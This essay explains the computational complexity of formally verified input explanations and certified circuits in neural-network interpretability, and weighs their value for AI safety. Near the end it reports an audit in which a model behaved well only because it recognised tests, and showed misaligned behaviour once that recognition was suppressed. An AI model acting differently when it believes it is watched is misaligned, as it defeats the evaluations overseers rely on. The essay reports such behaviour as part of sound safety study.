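*Verified SHAP*, to which Bassan and David Boetius contributed equally, shows that the scores for an actual network can be much easier to compute than in the worst case. For an image of a handwritten "2" divided into 64 blocks, the exact scores depend on $2^{64}$ sets of blocks, too many to check one by one. Boetius and colleagues computed the scores in 34 seconds, because the network's output was constant across large groups of sets and the program could handle each group at once. But on three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, the same program couldn't find tight bounds. No one could have predicted these results from the theorem or the number of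 features.

The precision of the weights can also affect how hard the problem is. Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers are long. With small whole numbers, a program can solve it quickly by keeping a table of every reachable total. In the ensembles paper, Bassan and colleagues use a similar method to compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time for a single linear model with small whole-number weights, although the general problem is #P-complete. For large ensembles of linear models, the problem remains #P-hard even with such weights.

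The difficulty also depends on the kind of explanation requested. The $\Sigma_2^P$ result applies to finding the smallest local set. Finding a subset-minimal set takes only one verifier query per feature, as in Bassan's algorithms. Each query is still a coNP problem, but verifiers can often solve it for moderately sized networks. Verifiers can't handle even one query for state-of-the-art models, so the distinction hardly matters for those models yet.

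The theorems also depend on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and all the explanations in the table would be efficient to compute. Showing that the smallest local set is harder to find than the smallest global one requires the stronger assumption that the hierarchy doesn't collapse to a lower level.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* states that finding the smallest local set "necessitates an exponentially large number of verification queries". Its theorem is weaker. It implies that no polynomial-time program can solve every case, even with a verifier that answers instantly, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. But a running time such as $n^{\log n}$ exceeds every polynomial and is still far below exponential. The theorem also doesn't imply that the task is infeasible for every network, only for the worst ones.

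### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) gave researchers a standard reason to read NP-hardness as exponential time. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three parts each. It states that, for some constant $c>0$, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. The assumption that P differs from NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems.

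That month, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that also counts the solutions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

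$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} .$$

The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, which refutes ETH. The running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and all the hardness results in the table still hold. But nobody can now use ETH to conclude from those results that the problems take exponential time.

The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't necessarily make explanations faster to compute either. Bassan and colleagues use a different problem, Subset Sum, to prove hardness for global explanations of linear models and for ensembles of two linear models. Fortnow points out that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

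The algorithm has no practical effect on verifiers for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on *Computational Complexity*, that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical SAT solvers already use.

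For an ensemble of $k$ trees, the program takes about $m^k$ steps. Ideally, $k$ would not appear in the exponent of $m$, so that adding trees would multiply the time by a factor that doesn't depend on their size. Problems that allow this are in a class called FPT. Ordyniak and co-authors showed in 2024 that checking sufficiency for tree ensembles is not in FPT unless FPT equals a larger class called W[1]. Bassan and colleagues show that the task is also no harder, in this sense, than k-Clique, the problem of finding $k$ points in a graph that are all connected to one another.

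Before it was refuted, ETH gave a reason to think that FPT and W[1] differ, since it implied that no algorithm for k-Clique could do much better than $n^k$ steps on a graph with $n$ points. The two classes may still differ because, as Fortnow notes, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The ensembles paper assumes that they differ, so its conclusion about trees still follows, but there is now less reason to believe the assumption. The hardness results for two linear models need only P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect them.

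## Certified circuits and the dispute over their value for AI safety

A sufficient explanation shows which input features determine a prediction, but not which parts of the network produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the insides of trained networks to find components that people can understand. Much of their work is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network (a circuit) that produces a given behaviour by itself.

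Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means running the network with everything outside the circuit replaced by chosen values. These may be zeros, averages, or activations (the numbers that neurons output) recorded on other inputs. If the network's output hardly changes, the circuit counts as faithful. Hadad and colleagues object that researchers check only a limited number of inputs and patches, and that a small change to either can stop the circuit's output from matching the full network's. Bassan and co-authors had already made the same complaint about heuristic explanations of inputs.

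### Turning a circuit into a verifier query

Write $f_G$ for the output of the whole network and $f_C$ for the output of the circuit $C$. Everything outside the circuit is $\bar C$. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's for every input $z$ in a region $Z$:

$$\forall z\in Z:\quad \|f_C(z\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta .$$

The patch $\alpha$ is fixed here, for example at zero, and $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around a few sample inputs. For a patching-robust circuit, the sample input $x$ is fixed and the patch varies. It can be any set of activations that inputs in the region produce outside the circuit, written $H_{\bar C}(Z)$:

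$$\forall \alpha\in H_{\bar C}(Z):\quad \|f_C(x\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f_G(x)\|\le\delta .$$

A verifier normally checks one network, but these definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network. To check input robustness, they feed both halves the same input, and the verifier searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$.

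To check patching robustness, they give the circuit the fixed sample and the full network an input that can vary. Extra connections copy activations from the full network into the places the circuit leaves empty. If the verifier proves that no input to the full network can push the circuit's output outside the tolerance, the circuit is certified. A version with three joined parts checks both kinds of robustness at once.

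### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network is trivially a faithful circuit, so researchers look for small ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses of "small" with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0 .$$

The network combines all six components with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. Equal values cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

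| Circuit | Kind of minimality | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| $\{v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5\}$ | quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it |
| $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ | locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it |
| $\{v_2,v_4\}$ | subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it |
| $\{v_1\}$ | cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components |

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ stops working if it loses only $v_2$ or only $v_3$, but still works if it loses both, because the two cancel. No part of $\{v_2,v_4\}$ works alone, yet it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$, which also works. The five-component example is less clear because removing any one component breaks it, which makes it locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal. The circuit with all six components shows the difference better, since it is quasi-minimal because it stops working without $v_1$,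 but not locally minimal because it still works without $v_6$.

Circuits that meet weaker definitions of minimality take fewer checks to find. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of $n^2$ checks.

### Why adding a component can break a circuit

For input explanations, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal result because sufficiency is monotone. Circuit faithfulness is not monotone in general. In the toy network, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, $\{v_1,v_2\}$ isn't, and $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is faithful again. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at the three-component circuit.

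The difference comes from patching. Holding an input feature at its actual value can't cause a new failure, because the feature was already allowed to take that value. Adding a neuron to a circuit replaces the neuron's patched value with the one it computes, which the earlier check may not have covered.

Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if the circuit passes both robustness tests at once, the region that supplies the patches contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could be produced by a single input there. The earlier check then already covers the new neuron's value combined with the other patches.

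The condition on mixtures is very demanding. The first layer's activations determine those of every later layer, so combining first-layer activations from one input with a later neuron's activation from another may produce a state that the network can never be in. Taken literally, the condition fails whenever a later neuron's activation varies across the region. Hadad and colleagues do not report testing it. The proof that the circuits are subset-minimal depends on this condition, but the robustness certificates do not.

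To look for the smallest circuit, they adapted the method that Bassan and Katz used to bound the size of explanations. On the digit network, which has 34 neurons, they searched for groups of up to three neurons whose removal breaks the match. If monotonicity holds, these groups give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits from the greedy search matched the bound and none fell below it, as one would expect if monotonicity held in practice. But each input took thousands of verifier queries, even on a network this small.

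### How often sampled circuits fail

Hadad and colleagues ran their main experiments on four small vision networks. Three classify images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and GTSRB, and the fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. The components are single neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the other three. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

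For each circuit, they took three images and tried to remove components one by one. The sampling method removed a component if the output stayed within the tolerance on those three images. The certified method removed it only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within the tolerance across the whole region around them. The table gives averages, and its last two columns list the sampling method first.

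| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that were robust | Circuit size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 vs 19.2 | 0.23 s vs 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 vs 15.8 | 0.31 s vs 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 vs 29.6 | 0.11 s vs 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 vs 6.8 | 0.01 s vs 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Sampled circuits also did poorly when the patches varied. Depending on the network, 33% to 63% of those found using zeros or averages as patches were robust.

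The sampling method used only three images, though, and would probably have done better if it had also sampled points around them. The test was also strict. On the three classification networks, a circuit failed if its score for the correct class differed too much from the network's, even if the predicted class stayed the same. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the circuit preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed.

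Robustness also depends on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46% of sampled circuits were robust at half the main radius, and none were at five times that radius. The claim in the paper's introduction that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits is therefore too strong. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so a circuit that is well within the tolerance on an image stays within it for small enough changes to that image.

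Sampling seems to find mostly the right components but miss some. At the main radius on MNIST, the sampled circuits lacked, on average, about four neurons that the certified circuits contained, and included fewer than one extra.

Stronger guarantees can also make a circuit less useful as an explanation, because the circuit may include most of the network. At the largest radius on MNIST, the certified circuits contained 29 of the 34 neurons on average. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 contained 66 of the 72 filters.

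### The hardness of finding small circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard these searches are in the worst case for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

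To explain even one prediction of a neural network, a set of input features has to guarantee that prediction for every value of the other features, whereas checking a circuit on one input takes a single run. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues fall between these cases because they have to work for infinitely many inputs, but only within a small region.

The problem remains difficult for shallower networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of popular heuristics, including one by Conmy and co-authors that removes components one at a time. Such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unnecessary parts and can fail on untested inputs.

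As with the theorems on input explanations, trained networks may be easier to analyze than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some may have helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### What Bassan and co-authors say about safety

The circuit paper, by Hadad and colleagues, connects most directly to safety. They write that "such guarantees are essential" because circuit discovery is tied to safety considerations, and they describe their work as a step towards "safer, more reliable circuits".

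Earlier papers by Bassan and colleagues claim less. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) says that the work has no "direct social ramifications", because it is mainly theoretical. The 2025 paper on ensembles includes a nearly identical statement. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* describes certified explanations as more suitable than heuristic ones for "safety-critical domains".

Bassan's homepage doesn't mention AI safety, and neither the circuit paper nor Bassan's June 2025 slides discuss deception by AI systems or catastrophic risk. Others would therefore have to make the case that certified circuits protect against these dangers.

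### Would a certified circuit reveal harmful behaviour?

A certificate proves that some components reproduce the network's output, within a tolerance, in a given region. It doesn't show what the components compute or whether the behaviour is harmful. To prove that a model never deceives its users, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a verifier to check for it.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that this kind of certainty is the right goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes as "pretty narrow" the hope of completely reverse-engineering a model to say "for sure there's no deception there". In an interview that year, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no "realistic world" in which people understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. This objection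 only partly applies to certified circuits, because a verifier can check a circuit that nobody understands, although that lack of understanding limits what people learn from the certificate.

Work on compact proofs connects guarantees and understanding more closely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and co-authors studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list can prove its accuracy, but takes a long time. Knowing how the model finds the largest number makes a shorter proof possible, by bounding the error in each step. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern add up.

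The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024, aims to prevent harm directly. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. Andrew Dickson objected the same year that such a proof is only as good as its model of the world, and that nobody has the data to model systems as complex as human bodies or societies accurately enough. Certified circuits avoid this problem because they concern only the network, but for the same reason they guarantee nothing about consequences in the world.

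### Is testing enough?

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team argues that researchers should judge methods by how well they work on concrete tasks related to safety. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activations into simpler parts. They improved its scores for accuracy and simplicity, but found it hard to say what the improvements were good for. They learned more by testing the technique on specific tasks, and simpler methods did better on several of them. One could also ask what certified circuits are good for, since Hadad and colleagues measure robustness, size and time but not whether the circuits help anyone predict or correct a model's behaviour.

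The team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt that suggested a test with those on a prompt that suggested real use, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

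Nobody proved that this method worked as intended, and Google DeepMind says it only partly solved the problem. But it corrected a misleading result on a model far too large for any verifier. The case also shows how ordinary testing can fail, which is one reason to want proofs. Existing certificates probably wouldn't have helped, though, because they cover small changes to chosen inputs, and a model that recognises a test will probably also recognise a slightly altered version of it.

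Nanda doesn't rely on any single method either, and in the interview with 80,000 Hours called for "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence in a system's safety. Proofs could belong in such a portfolio where they are feasible to compute. Marques-Silva takes a stricter view in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calling the rigour of logic-based explanations "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI". How much a proof adds depends on how much harm a rare failure would do and on whether the failure people fear lies inside the certified region. A bound on a small aircraft controller's output could justify an hour of computing. It is much less clear which region of inputs to certify for a language model.

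### Can verifiers catch up?

Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve, but they note that transformers remain a major challenge. The digit network in their experiments has about 10,000 parameters. Searching for a circuit adds computation because it takes many queries, each involving both the network and a copy of its circuit. Users can reduce the number of queries by choosing larger components, such as whole attention heads in a transformer, but the verifier still has to analyze the full network in every query.

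Circuit discovery methods without certificates already work on language models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits among the neurons of pretrained models and is meant to require less computation than methods that intervene on each component. Verifiers would have to scale up to language models, which are still growing.

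Hadad and colleagues suggest probabilistic and statistical guarantees as future work, and Bassan's slides propose certifying models during training. Either might extend the approach to larger models, though a probabilistic guarantee would give up some of the certainty that distinguishes certified circuits. The case for working on verifiers now is also stronger for someone who expects human-level AI to take longer. Nanda's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, because it thinks human-level AI could arrive that soon.
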